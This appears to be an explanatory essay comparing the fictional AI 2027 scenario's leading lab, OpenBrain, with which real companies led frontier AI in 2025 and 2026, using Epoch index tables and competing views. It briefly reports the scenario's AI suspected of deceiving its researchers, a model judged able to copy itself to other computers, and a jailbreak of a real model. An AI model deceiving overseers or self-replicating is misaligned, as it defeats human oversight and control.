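# Who led frontier AI in 2025 and 2026, compared with the single leading company in AI 2027

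## OpenBrain's lead in AI 2027, and what "months ahead" means

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It runs month by month from mid-2025, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are new and unreliable, to about 2030, by which time AI systems far more capable than any person direct most of the economy. The story centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which has the best AI systems in the world and uses them to make better ones. Its competitors are some months behind for nearly the whole story. The length of this lead is important to the plot because OpenBrain's managers have to decide whether to stop and examine a system that may be working against them, when stopping could let a rival catch up.

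Several real companies are at or near the frontier, the highest capability that any developer's models have reached at a given date. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One of them may have had a lead like OpenBrain's in 2025 and 2026, or they may have traded the top position. The answer depends partly on their models' record and partly on what counts as a lead.

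Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar forecast in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI system that its researchers suspect of deceiving them. The committee votes to continue in the "race" ending and to hold back in the "slowdown" ending. The authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and do not recommend either ending.

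The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about dates. According to a note of 22 November 2025 on the web edition, 2027 was the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do). Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance had reached one half, were somewhat later because they gave a good deal of weight to the years after 2027. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task the best company engineer can do, only faster and more cheaply, was 2030. A slower 2027 than the one in the story would therefore not refute their forecasts. They were more confident about 2025 and 2026, where they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

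OpenBrain's lead falls in that earlier, firmer period, but it is a premise rather than an extrapolation from a trend. AI 2027 introduces it in a parenthesis, after explaining that the authors made up a company to avoid singling out a real one: "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." The parenthesis includes no calculation for this figure. The authors have since graded it against events.

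### The lead from 2025 to 2028

OpenBrain numbers its models from Agent-0 in 2025 to Agent-5 at the end of 2027, with a separate "Safer" series in the slowdown ending. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent, a stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. The table shows how the gap between OpenBrain and its competitors changes through the story.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Who is behind, and by how much |
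|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0 on sale; Agent-1 in internal use | Other companies, 3–9 months |
| Early 2026 | Releases Agent-1 | Several rivals' public models match or exceed Agent-0 |
| Mid-2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | DeepCent, about six months |
| Late 2026 | Releases Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Others "seemed to be catching up" before the release |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2, which it does not release | Chinese spies steal Agent-2; the authors give no figure in months |
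| July 2027 | Agent-3 in internal use; releases Agent-3-mini | Trailing US companies release models that approach OpenBrain's automated coder of January |
| August–October 2027 | Agent-3, then Agent-4 | DeepCent, two months |
| Race ending, November 2027 | Agent-5 | DeepCent, three months |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 | Safer-1 | DeepCent level with OpenBrain, which has five times its computing power |
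| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Safer-3 | DeepCent "close behind" |

In 2026 the public sees a closer contest than the one inside the companies. Rivals match Agent-0 within months, one of them with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenBrain, which has been using Agent-1 in its own research all this time, responds by putting it on sale. Something similar happens late in the year with Agent-1-mini. A person in the story who followed only released models would see rivals catch up and OpenBrain pull ahead again, and might conclude that its lead was small.

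In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself from January 2027. It judges Agent-2 too dangerous to release because the model might be able to copy itself to other computers and survive there, but it would rather spend its effort on internal research anyway. When a developer uses a model in its own work before or without releasing it publicly, this is called internal deployment, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell how large the lead is.

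In February, spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so DeepCent briefly has nearly what OpenBrain has, though it still has to get Agent-2 to run efficiently on its own chips. OpenBrain then finishes Agent-3 in March, and by August DeepCent is progressing at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. OpenBrain's two-month lead is the gap in August, about half a year after the theft. After that, an American counter-intelligence sweep catches the last Chinese spy, and DeepCent has to train its own models.

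In the AI 2027 ending where OpenBrain races, its lead over DeepCent grows to three months by November 2027. China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it shuts off Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and as a result loses its lead within about two months. It recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private industry, to get the trailing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. AI systems are doing all the research on both sides by then, so OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead with five times DeepCent's hardware.

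American rivals play little part in the story after 2026. In July 2027 they lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but fail because it already has the president's support. In August the White House considers seizing their data centres on OpenBrain's behalf. In the slowdown ending, the five leading rivals close their AGI projects and their chiefs take seats in the merged organisation. In the race ending, they have no role. In the autumn of 2027, the argument against a pause is always that DeepCent is two months behind. Nobody at OpenBrain argues that it must hurry because another American company is about to pass it.

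That fits the dates given. In July, other American companies release something close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they are six months behind or slightly more, three times as far as DeepCent is in August. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because it sets their released models against OpenBrain's internal one, and they may have had better models in-house too. AI 2027 does not say whether they did. The story's contest, one company and one country against another, is simple largely because the story leaves this open.

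### The research multiplier, the time horizon and the capabilities index

OpenBrain's lead is self-reinforcing because its models speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", or research multiplier for short, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

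Algorithmic progress here means better methods, which get more capability out of the same computing power. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to it and the other half to growth in computing power, which AI help does not speed up in the short run. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. The multiplier also accounts for the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the number of AI workers would suggest. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are each thinking at about 50 times human speed, but they raise the multiplier only to about 50 because they spend so much of their time waiting for computing power.

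The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers working alone. Suppose they would halve the cost of training a certain model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress reached the same limits that human researchers would have reached years later.

The multiplier rises through the story from 1.5 to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 with Agent-3 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, so each month of lead comes to represent more progress. When DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, the multiplier is between 1.5 and 2, so the gap equals 9 to 12 months of algorithmic progress at the unaided human pace. In August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 in those two months, so the gap equals 20 to 50 months of progress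 at the human pace. The lead has shrunk by two thirds in calendar time but has at least roughly doubled in algorithmic progress. A three-month lead in November, at a multiplier of 25 or more, would equal over six years of progress. A lead of "3–9 months" in 2025, when AI help hardly affects the pace of research, is therefore much smaller than a lead of the same number of months would be two years later.

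Outsiders can't measure a real company's research multiplier. They can compare released models on better-defined measures, two of which come up often in arguments about who is ahead.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the length of task at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that the model works for four hours. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter, because it is that reliable only on easier tasks. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. It estimates that if the trend kept speeding up, AI systems might by March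 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. In the story that is enough to make a superhuman coder, though *AI 2027* is very uncertain about what horizon one would need.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is broader. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score for each model. The index uses overlapping results to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. A simple average would not work because developers do not run every model on every benchmark, and some benchmarks are far harder than others. With this method, a model that does well on hard tests can score high even if nobody has run it on the easy ones. The points have no meaning on their own, so a gap of five points is large or small only in relation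 to how fast the best score has been rising.

### Three ways to be months ahead

People who say that one company is so many months ahead of another may be talking about any of three quantities.

Time at the top is how long one company holds the best score on a chosen measure, including any time after it replaces its own leading model with a better one. The score gap in months is the leader's margin on a given day divided by the usual rate at which the frontier improves. Catch-up lag is the time from when one company reaches a level of capability to when the first rival reaches it.

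These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Two companies, Alder and Birch, compete on an index whose best score normally rises by one point a month.

| Date | Alder's best score | Birch's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 (new) | 98 |
| 1 May | 104 (new) | 98 |
| 1 July | 104 | 100 (new) |
| 1 November | 104 | 105 (new) |

Alder holds the top place from 1 January to 1 November, so its time at the top is ten months. On 1 January it leads by two points, which is a score gap of two months at one point a month. Birch first reaches 100 on 1 July and first reaches 104 or better on 1 November, each time six months after Alder, so the catch-up lag is six months. An advocate for either company could honestly say that Alder is ten, six or two months ahead, depending on the measure chosen.

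Each measure can also mislead in its own way. Time at the top is the easiest to read off a leaderboard, but it depends the most on release dates. A rival can end a company's lead by scoring a tenth of a point higher, and a company can stay first for a year by a margin too small to matter to users. When companies take turns releasing models, each may lead for a few weeks, which shows that the order changes often but reveals little about how far apart they are.

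One can calculate the score gap without waiting for a rival to respond. But it changes with every release (Alder's gap is two months in January, six in May and four in July), and it depends on the rate of progress used to convert scores into months. For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the gap is the number of doublings between the two models multiplied by the doubling time. A leader whose horizon is twice its rival's is four months ahead if horizons double every four months, and seven months ahead if they double every seven.

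Catch-up lag needs no assumed rate and comes closest to measuring how long a company could stand still before a rival caught up. But it can be measured only after the rival catches up, so the current leader's lag is always a minimum. On 1 June, Alder's lag was known only to be more than five months.

AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's lead by how many months later its rivals reach the same capability. In July 2027, for example, other American companies are approaching what OpenBrain could do in January. The figures for DeepCent also fit this reading. AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind in August and gives it a research multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. Measuring how long OpenBrain has been ahead would give a very different picture, since it has the most capable model in existence, including unreleased ones, from late 2025 until at least the autumn of 2027.

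AI 2027 counts unreleased models when it measures a lead, as a footnote about a real case shows. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. By release dates, DeepSeek was about a month behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. This correction is reasonable but incomplete, because DeepSeek must also have had R1, or something near it, for some time before releasing it. A fair lag would run from the day OpenAI first had that level of ability in-house to the day DeepSeek first had it, and outsiders knew neither date.

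The range "3–9 months" may mean that the nearest rival is three months behind and the farthest nine, or it may be an uncertain estimate of a single gap. A real company whose closest competitor needed three months to catch up would match OpenBrain's lead exactly on the first reading, but would be at the bottom of the range on the second.

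## Four views on whether there is a leader

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that they had been wrong about OpenBrain's lead. They had predicted a lead of at least three months. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they wrote that the race looked closer, "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies".

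This is a judgement about the lead, made in one sentence that names no company and includes no calculation or explanation. Elsewhere in the same post, the authors compared the scenario's predictions with actual figures. AI 2027 had predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, and the best actual score was 74.5%. It had predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. From comparisons like these, the authors calculated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

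The sentence also covers only the top American companies. If the nine months in "3–9 months" referred to the farthest rival, only the three-month figure has been graded. The grade is for the end of 2025, the cutoff for the whole exercise, so it excludes the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released early in 2026.

People interpret a lead of zero to two months in four ways. One company could usually be slightly ahead, or the lead could pass between two companies, or among four or five. It could also be an average over tasks in which different companies lead, in which case no company leads overall.

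### One company a few months ahead

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of losing control of advanced AI, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*. In it, MIRI researcher Max Harms objected to the scenario's use of one company to represent a whole industry. One of the scenario's authors replied that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, and he counted this against AI 2027. But he still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. He argued that if the companies had drawn level because OpenAI was faltering, regression to the mean would bring back "one company having a couple month lead in a few years".

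Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one, as when a student who does unusually badly on one test does better on the next without studying harder. The argument therefore works only if the industry normally has a single leader a couple of months ahead and a level field is the exception. Harms grants that OpenAI was once clearly in front, which gives this some support, but that was only one lead, when the industry was much smaller. The same history also fits an industry in which leads shrink as more companies invest heavily, and there are too few observations to tell which explanation is right.

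In the reply, the author also gives up much of the original claim. The author expects a lead of a couple of months to return in a few years, whereas OpenBrain's lead in the scenario is at least three months and already exists in 2025.

Kokotajlo has a separate argument that does not depend on what is normal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had predicted that many AI models would evolve in fierce competition, and pointed out that models were already regularly overtaking one another. Kokotajlo answered that AI has strong returns to scale, so small outfits will struggle against giant data centres and training runs. He thought that "the winner-take-all dynamics will intensify" once AI begins to speed up its own development. In another answer, he wrote that power was concentrating in the people who run the top three AI companies and might eventually concentrate in whoever runs the winner.

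Kokotajlo added that his group's wargames usually have one leading company and a handful of close followers, which he considered similar to the real situation. The wargames therefore give an active role to the American rivals, who have little to do in the story after 2026. The wargames and the story are easier to reconcile if Kokotajlo expects the long lead to develop as AI takes over research, and the 3–9 month lead the story gives for 2025 was too large. In that case, a close field in 2025 is only weak evidence against him, though the size of the lead that year couldn't count as evidence for him either.

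### Several companies within weeks of each other

Harms thinks it is wrong to describe either the present or the future as having a single leader. He writes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in important ways and are "largely within spitting distance of each other". He calls the idea of a front-runner with competitors three or more months behind "very wrong". He also considers the pressure that rival companies put on one another a big part of the story, and a scenario with only one serious American company has little room for it.

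Harms expects the companies to stay close because what one of them learns soon reaches the others. Researchers leave OpenAI for Google DeepMind, and non-disclosure agreements only partly stop them from sharing what they know. People from different companies talk at parties. Companies also publish some results and lose unpublished ones to spies. Harms calls these slipstream effects, though the more common term for ideas, staff or model outputs passing between developers is spillover. As evidence that spillover matters, he points to OpenAI, which had a clear lead and lost it.

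Harms then rewrites AI 2027 month by month for a crowded field. In his version, all three companies reach the level of Agent-1 by the end of 2025, perhaps only in-house, and Meta, xAI or DeepSeek may field noticeably worse agents. When something like Agent-2 appears around January 2027, competitors are already training models less than two months behind it. OpenAI may keep its version private at first, but by May Google DeepMind has a comparable one ready, and OpenAI releases its own to keep the attention. In August, when AI 2027 has OpenBrain far ahead of every American rival, Harms predicts "no clear frontrunner". He would not be surprised if China were level or even ahead by then, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of hardware.

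His figure of less than two months is close to the one Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on ten months later for the end of 2025, which is to his credit. But their figure is also an informed impression, so it doesn't independently confirm his. Spillover explains why followers catch up, but not how long they take. A researcher who changes jobs can share an idea right away, but the new employer still has to find the computing power and train a model that uses it. If that takes six months, a company could have a lead as large as OpenBrain's even with a great deal of spillover.

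### Two companies ahead of the rest

A year after Harms wrote, Steve Newman looked at the same companies and counted two leaders. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he argues that developing a frontier model now costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. In his view, three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, have spent the money without success.

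He dismisses Meta and xAI. Meta has never produced a general-purpose model at the frontier, which he blames on dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. xAI built two huge data centres in record time but could not use the first, Colossus 1, and is handing it to Anthropic.

Newman calls Google the most surprising failure of the three. It invented the key technologies, and it has money, chips, data and talented staff. As evidence that it has nonetheless fallen behind, he cites an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools in which fewer than 1% of respondents chose Google's Gemini. He also cites reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if they had to switch.

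This evidence is narrower than the conclusion. A preference for a coding tool reflects both the model inside it and what Newman calls the agent harness, the surrounding program that breaks a large project into tasks the model can handle. Google's model could be about as good as its rivals' but have a worse harness. Newman partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that Google may be struggling more with products than with raw model capability. He also warns that the survey's respondents may lean towards Anthropic, although that would distort the comparison between Claude and ChatGPT more than it would explain Gemini's near absence.

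Newman finds the race between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call", though he describes earlier leads. In his account, OpenAI was ahead for three years, mostly unchallenged, but scattered its efforts across video, wearable devices, shopping agents and a social network, while Anthropic concentrated on its models and its coding agent, Claude Code. He reports that by the turn of 2026 nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had taken the lead where it mattered most. OpenAI had recovered by the time he was writing, in the second quarter of 2026. Its GPT-5.5 was reputed to equal Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools. His best guess is that the two will "continue to play tag" and that everyone else will find it very hard to catch them.

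If insiders were right about the winter of 2025–26, the 0–2 month grade falls in a period when Anthropic led. But Newman doesn't say how many months ahead Anthropic was, and OpenAI caught up within two or three quarters at most. He gives a figure only for China's lag. He writes that the usual estimate is three to six months, but that the real lag is more like eight because Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in use. Eight months is within the range AI 2027 gives for OpenBrain's lead, but two companies hold that lead instead of one.

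Newman also offers a reason for the pair to stay in front that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. Early success brings investment, customers and talented staff, which produce more success. He thinks this explains the past few years better than self-improving technology does, because until recently AI tools were not good enough to speed up research much. His account is compatible with Harms's, since a leading company can attract money and people in the same year that its ideas leak to other companies.

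### No single ranking

A reader objected to the 0–2 month grade in the comments, saying it no longer seemed accurate to describe any company as being in the lead because the companies "have focused on different things and are ahead in different areas". The reader also asked how Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the forecast when they had given a lead without saying whose it was. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that he agreed with most of the comment's points. He disagreed with a separate point about when AI 2027 expects models to start learning continually, and did not name a leader.

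The lack of a named leader is a less serious problem than it seems, because someone can be confident that two companies are close without knowing which is ahead. The objection about different areas is more serious. Suppose that Alder, from the invented example, is three months ahead of Birch in coding and three months behind it in mathematics. Their average gap is zero, so a single figure for the whole field would hide both leads.

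Someone could put almost any serious developer on top by choosing the right leaderboard and month. Newman reports that many insiders were choosing OpenAI's tools for coding, research and other tasks with checkable answers, while Claude remained the favourite for brainstorming and writing. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took first place for web development on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had predicted that a Chinese company would top a major leaderboard within the year. It counted its prediction as correct, but added that Kimi K3's lead was on one task and was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

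Most of these leaderboards, however, don't matter for AI 2027, because OpenBrain concentrates on one skill, helping with AI research. A company could be behind in writing, web design and video and still fill OpenBrain's role if its models were months ahead at AI research. So the objection is strong against a claim of general superiority but weaker against the claim the scenario needs. It still has some force there, because AI research itself requires a mixture of skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of 2025 AI was helping a good deal with coding but not as much with the rest of the work. One company's models might be better at engineering while another's are better at choosing which experiments to run.

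### What the disagreement depends on

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Newman relies heavily on coding tools and on what professionals choose to use. Harms considers the best agent each company has, whether or not it is on sale. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, calls METR's time horizon for coding the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, while admitting that it has flaws. These measures can put different companies ahead on the same day. How long a company stays ahead also differs from how long its rivals take to match a given capability. If Anthropic was in front through the winter, it led for several months, but rivals could have been a few weeks behind on any one thing its models could do. The catch-up lag in AI research itself matters most to AI 2027 and is also the hardest to observe.

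Who leads would be easier to settle if companies released their best models promptly. The reader who objected to the grade thought they nearly did, with outsiders getting the best coding agents after about a month. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and the reader guessed that it did not yet have 4.6 when 4.5 came out. One of the graders agreed that the delay was short and regretted leaving it out of the post. With so short a delay, a lead hidden in-house could have been only a few weeks long. Harms expects similarly short delays into 2027, because companies need to show off their models to attract investors and staff. But within months of the grading, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos, which its own engineers could use but outsiders could use only for cybersecurity work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts withholding its best models only in January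 2027, so prompt releases in 2025 would not contradict the scenario.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether gaps will widen once AI does most of the research. Kokotajlo expects them to, Harms expects spillover between companies to keep pace, and Newman thinks the effect starts to matter in 2026 and benefits the two companies already in front. The past record can't settle this, because AI has helped so little that companies could stay level whether Kokotajlo or Harms is right. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times in early 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The effect on research as a whole must be smaller, since computing power still limits experiments.

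A better test will come when AI can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's April update defines an "automated coder" as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. He moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. If those dates are right, the race could stay close for another two years or more without disproving the idea that one company eventually pulls far ahead.

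People also disagree about whether a close race is dangerous. OpenBrain's pause in the slowdown ending uses up its lead within about two months. A company with a lead in the 0–2 month range could make at most roughly one pause of that length before losing its lead. Harms expects the companies to keep racing because they don't trust each other, unless the government takes them over. He also thinks a crowded field weakens security, since a company has less reason to guard a model's weights closely if a rival will give away an equally good model within months.

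Others think it is safer to have several leading companies. Sergey Alexashenko, commenting on the scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that AI agents with different designs, goals and training would check one another and could report a misbehaving system to the people overseeing it. Several evenly matched companies would supply that variety without anyone planning it, but they would also have the least time to act on a warning.

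## Which company was ahead, January 2025 to late 2026

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI had the best released model for most of 2025 and 2026. Google took first place from it twice in 2025, and Anthropic did so twice in 2026. OpenAI's lead over the next company was usually less than three months of progress. On some dates, the companies ranked in a different order on other tests. The tests measure different skills, and changing how a test is run can move a score by more than the gap between two companies.

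### Days at the top

Epoch AI keeps a list of the models that set a new record on the day they came out. The table below follows that list, starting with o1, which already held first place on 1 January 2025. o1 was an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Epoch's data ran to 1 September 2026, so the last two rows come from other sources.

| Released | Model | Company | ECI score | Days as the record |
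|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
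| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | at most 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 | at most 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | not known |

The 167 for GPT-6 Astra is Epoch's September figure, although SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reported 169 at launch. The 174 for Fable 5.2 comes from Globaia, which charts Epoch's data.

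In the 524 days from 1 January 2025 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the record for 485 days and Google for 39. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, but Google had released an experimental version on 25 March. Counting from 25 March gives OpenAI 479 days and Google 45. Neither Anthropic nor xAI led on any day before June 2026. No Chinese company has held the record. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

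Anthropic first took the lead with Fable 5, but three days after the model came out, the US government forced the company to withdraw it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic later restored access. For part of Fable 5's 86 days in the lead, the public could not use it, and the best model on sale was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower.

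Including the summer and autumn, OpenAI led on about 552 of the 677 days up to 9 November 2026, Anthropic on 86 and Google on 39. This is the best evidence for the view that the industry had one leader. The most widely circulated figure gives a very different impression. It comes from The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which used Epoch's data and reported 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. A reader could easily conclude that companies were overtaking one another every seven weeks.

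The 17 changes include every new record-setting model, even when the same company already held the record, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro. Epoch's September list has 17 such models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Fable 5. The 16 that had lost the record by then held it for a median of 48 days, which matches the seven weeks. The record passed to a different company only nine times, and companies held it for a median of 78 days at a time, or about eleven weeks.

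OpenAI's longest run in first place during the period lasted 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Counting by model also obscures this run because it splits it among four models. Epoch AI describes o1's stay of a little over three months as the longest since GPT-4's, which lasted about a year.

The autumn of 2026 is harder to reconstruct. Globaia counts 12 changes in the leading company from March 2023 to November 2026. Epoch's September list includes nine of them, and Astra and Fable 5.2 bring the total to eleven. The twelfth may be another model that led in the autumn, or Epoch may have re-estimated an older score, so Astra led for at most 67 days. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. If it scored above 174, Anthropic's second lead lasted eight days.

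### The size of the margin

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress. The next table converts each new record's margin over the best rival model into months at this rate. The last column shows the number of days until another company released a model that scored at least as high.

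| New record | Best rival model on that date | Score gap in months | Days until a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 6.4 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1, 142.7 | 1.7 | 16 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 2.1 | 216 |
| o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version), 145.8 | 1.4 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4, 146.9 | 2.6 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | 2.9 | 42 |
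| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 2.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 1.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0 | 1.1 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0 | 3.1 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.9 | 5.0 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.7 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's best, 165 | 1.7 | at most 67 |

The median score gap is about two months. Only three gaps are longer than three months, and all three were OpenAI's.

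The largest gap, 6.4 months, dates from when OpenAI had few competitors in reasoning models. DeepSeek cut it to two and a half months with R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic cut it to less than one month with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. So OpenAI began 2025 with a score gap as large as OpenBrain's but lost nearly all of it within eight weeks.

GPT-5.5 Pro had the next largest lead, five months, on 23 April 2026. Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each score, the range in which it thinks the true value probably lies. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval runs from about 159 to 165, and the interval for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 ends below 158, so OpenAI was very probably ahead. But the size of the lead depends heavily on which OpenAI model is counted. OpenAI's "Pro" models are expensive versions that use more computing power on each answer. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, which put it 2.3 months ahead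 of Opus 4.7. Without the Pro models, the same companies would have been in first place at every point up to June 2026, but OpenAI's lead that spring would look less like OpenBrain's.

Most of the other leads are less certain. Of the twelve records set in the 18 months from o1 to Fable 5, only four, all from OpenAI, have an interval that doesn't overlap the best rival's: o1, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. (GPT-5 has no interval of its own because Epoch fixes its score at 150 to set the scale.) Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ, but it is uncertain which is better. For example, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and both intervals are about six points wide.

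Astra's lead in September 2026 was 1.7 months by Epoch's scores (167, against 165 for Anthropic's best model) and 5.1 months by SentiSense's figures from the launch (169, against a previous record of 163), though both pairs come from the same index in the same month. The smaller gap is the better one to use because it compares the two companies' best models. The previous record may leave out Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only two days before Astra.

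Fable 5.2's margin in November could be the largest since o1's. It scored seven points more than Epoch had given Astra in September, a gain that takes six months at the usual rate. Epoch's trend line, extended to that week, gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range. But the usual rate may be out of date. According to Globaia's summary of a METR assessment, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that rate, a seven-point gain would take just under three months. Astra's score may also have changed since September, because Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive.

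### How long rivals took to catch up

A score gap can be a poor guide to how long a company's lead will last. Based on the gap when GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, Anthropic should have needed five months to match it, but it took 47 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored nearly five points more than Opus 4.8, which it had released twelve days earlier. Companies release improvements in jumps, and Anthropic had a stronger model in restricted use that spring. A score gap can also underestimate a lead. In April 2025, o3's margin over Google was equivalent to about two months of progress, but no rival strictly matched it for seven months.

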